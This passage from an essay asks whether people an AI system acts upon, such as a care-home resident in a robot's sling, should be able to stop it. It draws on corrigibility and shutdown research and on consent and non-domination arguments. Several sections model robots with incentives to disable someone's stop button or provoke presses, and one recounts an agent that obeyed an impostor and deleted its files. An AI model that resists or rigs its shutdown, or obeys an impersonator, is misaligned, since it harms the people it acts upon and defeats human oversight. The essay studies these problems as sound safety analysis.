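# Giving the People an AI System Acts Upon the Power to Stop It

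## The operator, the user and the person acted upon

Designers of AI systems usually give the power to shut a system down to the company that built it or the organisation that runs it. A *stop right* would also give the people a system acts upon the power to stop it. A patient, a care recipient, a passenger or a passer-by could make the system halt what it is doing to them, whether or not they own it, pay for it or have ever given it an instruction. The idea draws on research into whether advanced AI would let people switch it off, and on much older arguments about consent and control over one's own body. It also creates a practical problem, because anyone could halt the machine at the wrong moment.

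Suppose a care home leases a lifting robot, a machine with a padded sling that moves people between bed and chair. Staff set which rooms it serves, how fast it lifts and which residents it may handle. A care worker instructs it to move a resident from her bed to her chair. The resident says "stop" when she is about half a metre above the mattress, while her roommate looks on from the other bed. Lifting is an ordinary care task, and AGE Platform Europe, a network of older people's organisations, includes lifting people from beds or the floor among the uses of care robots and assistive technology in its *2024 HRC digital technologies and disability consultation* (2024). It attributes the spread of such machines to staff shortages and tight budgets.

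The care home is the *operator*, the person or organisation that deploys an AI system and sets what it does. The manufacturer is the developer, though it may keep a remote link to the machine that gives it some of the operator's powers. The care worker is the *user*, who gives the system instructions while it is working. The resident is the *person acted upon*, which means anyone whose body, property, data or situation the system changes, whether or not they chose or instructed it.

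A *principal* is a person whose instructions the system follows by design. The home's manager and the care worker are principals here, but the resident may not be. If the robot takes commands only from a staff tablet, her saying "stop" has no effect. She then lacks *standing*, which means being among those whose stop the system must obey. A person can have standing without being a principal, and much of the proposal depends on this distinction. For example, the resident could be able to stop the lift but not to send the robot for her cardigan.

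A *bystander* is a person acted upon only because they are nearby, with no relation to the operator or the user. A courier who has to press himself against the corridor wall as the robot passes is a clear case. The roommate's case is slightly unclear. During this lift she is merely nearby, and the robot acts upon her only by capturing her on camera and swinging its arm past her bed. But she lives in the home, deals with the operator herself, and may be in the sling tomorrow.

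One person can fill several of these roles. A disabled woman who directs her own robot at home is both the user and the person acted upon, and if she leased the machine and chose its settings, she is also the operator. The care worker is a user, but he becomes a person acted upon when the sling frame traps his hand. *AI Has No Rights* (Hodel and Kotut, 2025) describes a teacher who uses a language model to write quizzes and grade essays. She is the operator of the classroom system and answers to pupils and parents, but she is also a stakeholder in the underlying model, with her own complaints against its provider. A person's role therefore depends on their place in a particular action, so a rule that assigns stop controls by job title will get some cases wrong.

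### Refusing, stopping, overriding, correcting

People who talk about "control" over a machine often run together four powers that come apart in the care home.

| Power | What the resident might say | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | "Not this morning, I'll wait for the nurse." | The lift never begins |
| Stopping | "Stop." | The lift under way ceases |
| Overriding | "Take me to the window instead." | Another action replaces the one the system chose |
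| Correcting | "Never lift me before my painkillers have worked." | Later lifts change |

The case for a stop right is mainly that a person may discover a problem she could not have known about until the action began, when it is too late to refuse. The resident may have agreed to the lift at eight o'clock and discovered at five past that the sling digs into her bad hip. Correction afterward would come too late, at least for this lift. Stopping is also a more modest power than overriding, since it ends an action without directing what happens next. An operator who grants it gives up only the ability to finish a particular action against the person's wishes.

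While she is in mid-air, stopping and overriding are harder to separate than they appear in the table. A robot that freezes leaves her hanging. Engineers speak of a *safe state*, a condition in which a system can stay halted without the halt causing harm, and for a half-finished lift the nearest one may well be the mattress. Lowering her onto it is then part of the stop, even though the motors have to run for a few more seconds. In some machinery the problem is much worse. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running technologies, gives the example of chemical process plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent.

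Perez also recounts an incident that shows why the powers need to be separate. A stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner and began giving it orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. Perez rightly treats this as a failure to check who was speaking. But the three results differ greatly in how much harm they do. If the stranger could only have paused the agent, the owner would have lost some working time. He also got the deletion and the privileges because the agent did not separate the power to stop it from the power to command it. A home that wants to let residents, or even visitors, stop a robot while it is lifting someone has good reason to keep that control separate from the one that changes the robot's settings.

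### Corrigibility and whose button it is

*Corrigibility* is a system's disposition to accept shutdown and correction without resisting or manipulating the people who make those decisions. Researchers named this property because they did not expect it to arise by itself. A system can usually pursue its goal better if it stays switched on, so it may have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody built in anything like a wish to survive. Carey and Everitt (2023) give this reason in *Human Control* for expecting that more capable systems may resist corrective instructions.

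The early definitions of corrigibility describe a system's relationship with insiders, the people who build or operate it. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues listed what a corrigible system should do, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the list. The system should tolerate or assist programmers who try to alter it or turn it off, and it should not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, and it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it evolves. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger quote a shorter definition by Soares and colleagues that refers to the system's "creators", but they write of "human operator(s)" in their own text. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper on systems that learn their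 goals from human behaviour, treats the shutdown button as a last resort for when a system ignores its operators' instructions.

The researchers used nouns such as "programmers" as placeholders, not as a policy on who should be able to stop a system. They wanted to know whether a system would accept a stop from anybody at all. In the 2026 paper's own version of the problem, agents must shut down in certain circumstances "when requested to do so". That wording doesn't specify who makes the request, so a resident's would fit as well as an engineer's. Carey and Everitt speak of a "human overseer", yet in their chatbot example the shutdown instruction comes from the user, who is also the person the conversation affects. The question of who should hold the button hardly comes up when one person fills both roles, but it does come up in the care home, where one person holds the tablet and another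 is in the sling.

Operators have begun to build fairly good stops for themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains and monitors its most capable models from training to release. The safeguards include a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. *Control Room*, OpenAI's page on that system, adds that it connects every research workload in which a model produces output. OpenAI built the system to keep working when other systems fail, and if it does go down, model output stops. As recently as early October, Perez wrote that no leading developer's safety framework provided for halting a model already running.

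The comparison with the care home is loose. OpenAI built its system for the safety and security risks of increasingly powerful models, and it covers research jobs on the company's own infrastructure, not the care of residents. Still, a resident's "stop" would need much the same engineering: a channel that reaches the machine every time, a known delay, and a default of halting when something breaks. The delay would have to be far shorter than thirty-five seconds, because the resident could be hanging in a sling during that time.

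A woman being carried by a lifting robot may be unable to stop it because no microphone or button connects her to the motors, or because the operator has reserved that control for staff. Either is more likely than the robot scheming against her. Perez found gaps of both sorts in a collection of some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different laboratories coded independently. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, no stop occurred. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the missing element for physical harms was mostly the technical capacity to halt the system. For informational, economic and societal harms it was mostly legal or institutional, in that someone could have intervened in practice but nobody had clear authority to do so. The percentages deserve some caution, because incident reports are an uneven record and it is hard to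 code whether anyone could have stopped a harm. The split does suggest that a legal right to stop a lifting robot would do little for the people it carries unless someone also installed a way for them to stop it.

### Where the proposal comes from

No single work seems to have set out a right for care recipients, or for affected people generally, to halt an AI system mid-action, though several come close in different ways.

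The UN's independent expert on the rights of older persons discussed robots and assistive technology in the Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent Expert on the enjoyment of all human rights* (2017). According to AGE Platform Europe's *Assistive technologies and robots*, the expert wanted older people to be able to accept or refuse such support on the basis of simple and accurate information, and held that consent was more than an administrative requirement.

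Hodel and Kotut go further and come closest to a direct proposal. Ideally, in their view, AI systems would affect only people who have explicitly approved them. Before a system affected anyone, its operator would publish a statement of its purpose, data, risks and expected benefits, then obtain informed approval from everyone it would affect, including those affected indirectly by other people's use of it. Anyone affected without approval, or in a way that departed from the approval, could file a complaint, which might lead to consequences such as a financial penalty or a halt to the system's development or deployment. In their classroom example, parents approve a teacher's system but later learn that the information about its environmental impact was wrong, and the teacher stops using it.

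In the care home, this would give the resident a say before the robot arrived and a remedy after it had hurt her, but nothing new at the moment she says "stop". Hodel and Kotut also concede that universal explicit approval is "practically infeasible", and offer it as a way of rethinking regulation. A stop in the moment is easier to arrange in one respect, because nobody has to list everyone the system might affect or explain the system to them, and the resident needs only to know that her hip hurts. But it helps only people who can tell that a system is acting upon them. If an algorithm downgrades someone's benefit claim without her knowledge, she has no moment at which to object, and the approval and complaint route may be more useful to her.

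*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a technical paper on stop buttons for highly general AI agents, treats who may press the button and apply a correction, and under what circumstances, as an open question for policy makers. It suggests that if such agents become fast and powerful enough, emergency services may need to stop them without first consulting the owners. This would give someone other than the owner access to the button, but for public safety rather than on behalf of the particular person the agent is acting upon.

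Perez's inquiry centres on who may stop what, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. The simplest case in the study is the escalator, whose red button anyone present can press. It is a useful precedent for a bystander's stop, though bystanders do not always press the button. In February 2026 a man fell and was caught at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none of them pressed the marked button; he died ten days later. This was a *missed stop*, a wanted halt that did not happen. The opposite failure is a *false stop*, a halt that nobody with standing wanted or had reason for. On an escalator, a false stop can injure people.

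The proposal therefore combines work from several fields. Alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, contributes the idea of a system that accepts a halt. The reasons for giving control of that halt to the person acted upon come largely from care ethics and disability thought. Law already includes rights to stop, especially in medicine and research, and the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar control for whoever oversees them. Robotics provides the switches, sensors and brakes. These parts were made for different purposes and do not fit together perfectly. A patient's withdrawal of consent can take effect as soon as she speaks, while a motor with a person hanging from it needs time and a safe place to stop.

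## What corrigibility theory assumes about who presses the button

In *Utility indifference*, an early sketch of the shutdown problem, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully knows and one person sitting in a room with "their finger on a detonator" in case it turns on humanity. That person protects everyone else. Later researchers replaced the detonator with a button and worked out definitions and proofs, but they mostly kept a single human at the button, or a group whose members all agree. Each of their guarantees protects particular people, who may not include the resident in the sling.

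### The programmers' button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) reduces the problem to three steps. An agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have made a first attempt to write their goals as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, but they do not trust it. They also have a second utility function that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two so that the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, neither prevents nor provokes a press, builds only successors that also obey shutdown, and otherwise pursues the programmers' goals.

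The human in this model is the programming team, and the agent pursues whatever goals the team wrote down. Other people appear only in the examples. One AI, built to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, drugs people and resists being switched off. Another is constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives, and stopping its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby. The people affected in these examples have no way to shut the AI down themselves.

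Suppose a lifting robot expects 6 units of utility from finishing a lift. If its designers set the reward for shutting down at 4, it scores higher by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If they set it at 8, it scores higher by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. Soares and colleagues proved the general version of both results, then examined a remedy based on Armstrong's work, called *utility indifference*. When the agent is shut down, it receives the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The robot gets 6 either way, so it gains nothing by interfering.

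This calculation does not depend on who presses the button. The agent observes only that the button is down, so the compensation would work as well for the resident as for a programmer. Its two defects would also affect her. An agent of this kind will not give up any utility, however little, to keep its shutdown mechanism working, so a robot that could lift slightly faster by disconnecting her button would disconnect it.

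The agent also gains by arranging a press whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails. The agent builds a small arm that presses its button if the coin lands tails. Its expected utility rises from 5 to 10, because with each press it receives the utility it would have expected without one, which is 10. Whenever a lift was going badly by the operator's standards, a lifting robot with the same flaw would have a reason to jolt the resident until she said "stop".

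The problem extends beyond this formula. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about agents that could interfere with a shutdown button. By the first theorem, an agent that would rather stay on will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that would rather shut down will reliably try to cause it. The proof needs six fairly modest conditions. The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on the other options available, and its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). It thinks at least one step ahead. It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome, it is indifferent when probability moves between outcomes it ranks equally, and it attaches no value to tampering or not tampering in itself. Such an agent interferes with the button because doing so makes its preferred outcome more likely.

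This result doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but by the second theorem such neutrality is rare. Here Thornley also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it can rank any two prospects or treat them as equal. His example is an agent that prefers to discover more facts. It might discover 0 to 5 facts in a short run that ends in early shutdown, or 0 to 5 in a long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, the agent can be neutral about at most 6, so in at least 30 it has a preference about how long it runs.

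The third theorem is about what a patient agent will give up to avoid being shut down. If the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. An agent too impatient to make such trades would be safer but much less useful.

Thornley calls an agent shutdownable if it "shuts down when we want it to shut down". He assumes that all humans want the same things, but acknowledges in a footnote that this is false and sets the matter aside. The assumption fails in the care home when the resident wants the robot to stop and the care worker, who is late for the next room, wants it to finish. The theorems still apply, since they depend on the agent's preferences about a button and not on who owns it. If the resident gets her own button, a capable robot can have preferences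 about that button too.

### Why an uncertain robot would wait

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made the robot uncertain about what its human wants, so that a press of the switch gives it evidence of what that is. The robot has an action in mind, say a lift, which is worth an amount U to the human. Only the human knows whether U is positive or negative. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the lift and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

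A rational human lets the lift proceed when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is the larger of U and 0, or max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Averaging over the robot's uncertainty, with E for expected value, gives:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

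The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. Suppose the lift is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 2 = 6. Waiting has an expected value of 8, because the human stops the bad lifts and allows the good ones. The robot would therefore lose 2, by its own objective, if it disabled the switch.

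The robot has a reason to preserve its off switch only if the human's decision to press it is connected to U, the action's value to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human pressing the switch with lightning tripping it at random. With lightning, the robot completes the lift with some fixed probability p, so waiting is worth p × E[U]. This lies between E[U], the value of acting, and 0, the value of switching off, so waiting never beats the better of those two options and the robot has no reason to preserve the switch.

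The game has one human, whose utility the robot maximises, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that at the extreme this player could stand for the whole human race. They later add a designer who builds the robot for an unknown customer and knows only how customers' preferences vary, but the customer still holds the switch and the robot still serves the customer. They mention adding a second human as a complication for future work.

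### Splitting the human in two

The care home adds a second human, the resident. The following extension is not in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper, and its numbers are invented. The robot serves the operator, whose utility from a lift, Uₒ, is +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, as before. The resident holds the button and presses it whenever her own utility, Uₛ, is negative, which happens with probability 0.3 and is independent of Uₒ. For example, the sling might dig into her hip as often when the lift benefits the operator as when it doesn't.

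Acting at once is still worth 6. If the robot waits for her, it completes 70% of the lifts, and those are no better for the operator than the ones she stops. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so the robot gains 1.8 by disabling her button. This holds even though she is perfectly rational and the robot is uncertain about what the operator wants, because whether she presses does not depend on how much the lift is worth to the operator.

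She could regain her protection if her interests coincided with the operator's, so that Uₛ was negative exactly when Uₒ was. She would then stop the bad 20% of lifts and no others, and waiting for her would be worth 8. She could also regain it if the robot valued her welfare directly, maximising Uₒ + wUₛ, where w is the weight on her utility. Suppose a lift is worth +2 to her when it suits her and −20 when it does not.

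| Case | Acting at once | Waiting for her |
|---|---|---|
| Her press is independent of Uₒ | 6 | 4.2 |
| She presses exactly when Uₒ is negative | 6 | 8 |
| Her press is independent of Uₒ, but her utility has weight w | 6 − 4.6w | 4.2 + 1.4w |

In the last row, the operator loses an average of 1.8 per lift because of her button, and the button spares her an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6. The robot therefore does better to wait whenever 6w is more than 1.8, which means whenever w is above 0.3.

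Most real cases probably fall between the first two rows, where her presses are loosely related to what the operator cares about. In this example, good lifts are four times as common as bad ones and the amounts at stake are equal, so waiting beats acting only if she is more than four times as likely to press during a bad lift as during a good one. Her stops for injuries might meet that condition, since an injured resident costs the home money, takes up staff time and harms its reputation. Her stops out of embarrassment, or to wait for her daughter's phone call, probably would not, because neither shows up in the operator's figures.

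A diligent operator makes the resident's position worse. Suppose the manager also watches every lift and halts the ones with negative Uₒ. The robot gets 8 by waiting for the manager alone and 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 by waiting for both of them. Her button now reduces the robot's payoff by 2.4 per lift, and the weight on her utility would have to exceed 0.5 for the robot to have a reason to keep it connected. A robot could accept every correction from the manager's tablet, and so count as corrigible, while having a standing incentive to disconnect the resident's button.

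Today's lifting robots are unlikely to calculate whether to disable a button. But a manager deciding whether to lease the model with a resident's button faces the same calculation. If the manager counts only the operator's figures, leaving the button out is worth 1.8 per lift.

A robot that defers because it is uncertain will therefore defer to the resident only if her press is informative about something it values. Other approaches don't have this limit. Utility indifference gives the robot the same utility whoever presses the button and for whatever reason, though Soares and colleagues found defects in it. They also point out that a simple machine is straightforward to program to shut down when a button is pressed. A robot programmed this way can stop when the resident presses the button, without estimating how informative her press is.

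### When she is mistaken, or the robot knows more

Even a robot that serves the resident alone might have reason to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and a toddler could hardly recognise a driving problem or respond to one. They add that the same argument "clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability". That is welcome, but the distinction rests on the ability to reason, so the argument may still apply to a resident with dementia.

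They have a formula for the trade-off. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then:

gain from waiting = σ² × R − |μ| × C

R is the average rate at which the human becomes more willing to let the robot proceed as U rises, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices track U closely, but not when the robot is confident and the human often disagrees for no good reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a robot with too much uncertainty would defer too often to be of much use.

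A simpler calculation, again not from these papers, shows how demanding this is. Suppose a lift either helps the resident or harms her by the same amount, and the robot is 95% sure that it helps. Suppose also that she is equally likely to choose wrongly whether the lift is good or bad. Waiting beats acting only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time, so she has to be right more often than the robot. As machines get better at judging what is good for people, this standard would exclude many residents who don't have dementia.

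The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. In 2025 Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their version a person and an AI have the same payoff, and each may see something that the other does not. In one example the AI writes code to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

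| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. So an AI can have a reason to bypass the off switch even when it is helping a rational person whose goals are identical to its own.

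Giving the person more information does not always make the AI defer more often. In a variant with three system versions, letting the person see the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the AI then defers in fewer situations. Garber and colleagues found a simple rule only for two extreme cases. The AI can always defer to a rational person who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer to a person who knows nothing beyond what it knows.

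The resident and the robot are at neither extreme. She can feel her hip, and the robot can measure the load on each strap. In this theory she gets a say because she knows things the robot doesn't, so a robot that learned to read pain from her face would have less need of her "stop". She might reasonably reply that she meant "stop" as more than information about her pain. Garber and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that the shared payoff may leave out part of what the person cares about. If it does, they say, an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise that payoff may be a cause for concern.

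### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt provide the definition that is easiest to adapt to the resident. They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the system and any subagents always shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to do worse if the system continued. The system must behave in a way that ensures this.
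- **Caution:** the human's expected utility if the system shuts down is at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral outcome.

They prove that such a system benefits the human, meaning the human's expected utility is at least zero. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the system to stop and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would give the human an expected utility of at least zero.

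The human in this proof could be anyone. Carey and Everitt note that a system is shutdown instructable only "relative to a particular human and interaction", so a lifting robot might meet the definition for the care worker and fail it for the resident. To protect the resident, its designers would have to make her both the person who requests shutdown and the person whose utility is used in the conditions.

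Suppose she is asleep when the robot starts to move her. The robot may be perfectly obedient, in that it would halt if she asked, but she can't ask. She still counts as vigilant if lifts generally do her good, because vigilance depends on what she knows, and while asleep she knows nothing that makes this lift look harmful. The guarantee also still holds, since it concerns an average, but it does nothing for her in the one lift where a strap has slipped.

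The proof still holds if a confused resident says "stop" during lifts that are going well, because a vigilant person may request shutdown more often than necessary. She may never get to her chair, but the guarantee is only that she ends up no worse than neutral. In the off-switch game, by contrast, every mistaken stop weakens the robot's reason to wait. For people with dementia, this difference is an argument for requiring obedience outright instead of hoping that uncertainty will produce it. The dangerous case is a resident who is in pain and does not connect it with the sling, or can no longer find the word "stop". She does not meet the vigilance condition, so the guarantee does not cover her.

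Caution is the condition that matters most while a robot is holding a resident in the air. Carey and Everitt included it to close a loophole in which a system makes itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant human would rather let it continue. A lifting robot does this by accident every time it picks somebody up. The resident may wish the lift had never begun and still prefer finishing it to hanging half a metre above the mattress. Carey and Everitt suggest treating each moment of a longer task as a separate shutdown problem. Caution would then have to hold while she is in the air, and the robot would always need an acceptable way to put her down.

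Their framework also covers a change of mind, such as that of a resident who agrees to a lift at eight o'clock and objects at five past. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to *non-obstruction*, which roughly means that if the human came to want something different and stayed vigilant, the system would still leave them at least as well off as a shutdown would. A system that ignored the resident's objections and stopped only when it worked out for itself that a lift was bad for her would often get the right result, but it would obstruct a resident who simply wanted the robot to obey her.

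These conditions are hard to meet because vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could build a system to maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt examined three earlier algorithms and found that none reliably produces a shutdown instructable system. Their own algorithm does, but only if the system already understands what vigilance and caution are.

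### One principal or a wider circle

Some researchers would deliberately leave the care home resident out of the definition of corrigibility. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI systems whose overriding objective is to empower "designated human principals" to guide, correct and control them. There may be several principals, but somebody has to designate them, and a care home's residents are unlikely to be chosen.

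In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that earlier proposals tended to give a system a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and then add corrigibility as a constraint. He argued that the goal itself gives the system a reason to resist shutdown. He expects even goals that people endorse to become distorted as a system improves itself, and eventually to turn the system against people. He proposes instead a system that has no views about how the world ought to be, defers entirely to its human operators, and is indifferent to being shut down.

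This is an objection to putting any weight on the resident's utility. A robot that valued her comfort would have a reason to stay on when the operator wanted it off and she still needed moving. On Harms's view, the weight should be zero, not 0.3. Keeping the circle of people who control the robot narrow also has practical advantages, since the robot never has to choose between people and an impostor has fewer people to imitate. Carey and Everitt add that users sometimes make unreasonable or harmful requests, so designers may need to limit what users control.

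Such a robot is only as considerate as its operator. Harms accepts that these agents would be "amoral". He calls the strategy "extremely dangerous" and thinks slowing AI development would be much wiser. The robot might still handle the resident gently, because an injury is hard to undo and the operator might regret it. But it will put every resident to bed by five if a manager who is short of staff wants that.

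In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman left the question of who may press the button to policy makers. He also remarked that corrigibility is a technology for creating control. Somebody has to hold that control, and even people who find Harms's approach promising worry that it would concentrate power. Human staff are an informal check on the organisations they work for. A care worker who is told to lift a crying woman in a sling can refuse or stall. If a perfectly obedient machine replaces the care worker, that check disappears. The same worry is far more serious for a system that could run much of a company or an army. Carey and Everitt suggest that control by some democratic process may be better than control by individual users, but they note that a democratic process can also produce inappropriate requests. Such a process would also be too slow to stop a lift that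 is already under way.

The two sides may disagree less about the resident's power to stop the robot than about her welfare. An operator could instruct the robot to halt when she tells it to. The robot would then obey her because it obeys the operator, without any goal of its own concerning her comfort, so Harms's main objection would mostly not apply. But the operator could withdraw the instruction as soon as it became inconvenient. A manufacturer could prevent that by wiring her stop control into the motors, or a law could forbid the operator to remove her power to stop the robot. With the control wired in, the operator would no longer have complete control of the robot. A strict defender of the single-principal position would count that as a loss, though it is a fairly small one because she could only stop the robot, not direct it.

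## Arguments from consent, care ethics and disability

Corrigibility theory can explain why a robot would or would not obey a resident who says "stop", but not whether its operator owes her the power to stop it. Philosophers have developed at least four arguments relevant to this question, based on consent, power, voice and knowledge. They support protections for different people, and not all of them support giving the resident herself the power to stop the robot.

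### Permission she can take back

The argument from consent needs only a few premises:

1. Nobody may hold or move a competent adult without her permission, except in an emergency.
2. Permission for something that takes time lasts only as long as she goes on giving it.
3. The robot holds the resident throughout the lift.
4. So once she says "stop", the home no longer has permission to continue, and it must end the lift as soon as it safely can.

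The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Someone who agrees to a haircut can leave halfway through, because agreeing did not give the barber a right to finish. Permission can be withdrawn even when nobody can honour the withdrawal at once without doing harm, which explains the apparent counterexamples. An airline passenger cannot leave a flight over the ocean, and a surgeon who hears "stop" in the middle of an operation under local anaesthetic still has to close the wound. The resident in the sling is in the same position for a few seconds. She has withdrawn permission to take her to the chair, and the home still has a duty not to drop her.

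This conclusion gives the resident only a right to have the lift stopped when she asks, and a care worker who pressed a stop key whenever the resident said "stop" would fully satisfy that right. Consent justifies giving her a control of her own only if relaying her "stop" through staff is too slow or too unreliable. That is probably true in a home that leased the robot because it was short of staff, since the care worker may already be in the next room. If somebody stands by with a hand on the switch during every lift, consent alone gives no reason to install a second switch.

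The argument also covers fewer people than a general stop right would. The courier in the corridor has a claim not to be hit by the robot, but nobody needs his permission to drive it past him. The roommate's complaint about the camera concerns privacy rather than touch. It may still be serious, as Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, through interviews with 67 older people, family carers and professional carers in Switzerland. One family carer pointed out that you can put a robot away, while sensors built into a home run all day. A person who cannot get out of bed cannot leave a camera's view, so she has no way to withdraw unless someone gives her one.

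### Living at someone else's discretion

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked, even if he never does. Pettit called the opposite condition freedom as non-domination. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the idea to AI by asking who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. People exposed to a risk usually depend on those who decide about it. That dependence becomes domination when the exposed people cannot limit the decision-makers' power to expose them.

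Their main example is the robotaxi. The company does not dominate its passengers, because they chose the ride and the company is accountable to them. It does dominate pedestrians and other drivers, who cannot keep its cars off their roads except by campaigning for a ban, and for whom traffic law is the only limit on how the cars behave. The care home resident is somewhere between the two. She may have chosen the home, but perhaps years before the robot arrived, or her family may have chosen it for her. Moving out is also much harder than not hailing a taxi. Applied to her, the argument is:

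1. One party dominates another if it can expose her to risk at its own discretion, even if it is considerate in practice.
2. The resident depends on the home to get out of bed, and the home decides when, how and how fast the robot lifts her.
3. A working stop control would limit that discretion while the lift is under way.
4. So the home should give her one, unless some other check limits its discretion equally well.

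Douglas and colleagues would probably rely on the "unless". Their remedy is to make the decision-maker responsible, which means that it has an obligation to manage the risk, must account for its decisions, and deserves blame if it fails. They accept that a decision-maker that neglects this obligation dominates the people who depend on it. The resident's freedom then depends on whether the manager takes the obligation seriously, which leaves her uncomfortably close to the slave with the kindly master. Inspections and penalties help, because they give the manager a reason to behave well that does not depend on his character, but they come after the lift, whereas a stop control works during it, whatever the manager's attitude.

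The stop has this advantage only if the manager cannot switch it off. If the home can disable it in a settings menu, the person using it still depends on the home's goodwill. Non-domination is therefore a better argument than consent for wiring the control into the motors or protecting it by law.

The same reasoning limits who else should have a stop. If any visitor could halt any lift, for any reason or none, that visitor would hold arbitrary power over the woman in the sling. So an argument for giving the resident control over her own lift also counts against giving the courier control over it, except perhaps when he can see that a strap has slipped.

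### A say for those affected

Many democratic theorists hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, adopts a version of this principle for AI, under which those who take part in, use or are affected by an activity ought to control it. A case for the stop right follows quickly:

1. People should have a say in decisions that affect them, in proportion to how much is at stake for them.
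2. A lift affects the person in the sling far more than anyone else.
3. Some of the decisions that matter to her, such as whether to go on after the sling has begun to hurt, arise only during the lift.
4. So she should have a say during the lift, and it should outweigh other people's.

The first premise is hard to limit. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that it is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who belongs to the group. He thought the only consistent solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Bogiatzis-Gibbons acknowledges that, in practice, it is hard to say exactly who an activity affects and how much, and that the answer may change rapidly. Democratic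 decisions also take resources, so a society can make only a limited number of them. He proposes collective measures, such as public registers of government AI systems, an oversight power separate from the executive, and citizens' assemblies.

Giving people a say is also different from giving each of them a veto. If one pupil's parents could block a system that the whole school uses, the other parents would have no say. Even Hodel and Kotut, whose ideal is universal approval, move away from an individual veto in parts of their scheme. They suggest scoring a system by the share of affected people who approve of it, and letting representatives answer for large groups. A system that scored 90% would still act upon the remaining tenth without their approval. Hodel and Kotut also doubt that a merely political or aesthetic disagreement should be enough to support a complaint. By that standard,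 the resident could complain that the sling hurts, but perhaps not that she finds it humiliating to be winched out of bed.

I think the argument still works for her, though mostly because her case is so lopsided.

Nobody else has as much at stake in whether she stays in the air, so a say in proportion to her stake is close to a veto. When a system affects everyone in a town a little, as robotaxis do, the same principle supports a vote or a public hearing rather than a stop button for every pedestrian.

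### Who notices first

The last of the four arguments is practical:

1. Whoever is likely to notice a harm first should have a way to stop it, provided that false stops do not cost too much.
2. The person in the sling is often the first to notice that a strap is slipping, that her hip hurts or that she is about to faint.
3. So she should have a way to stop the lift.

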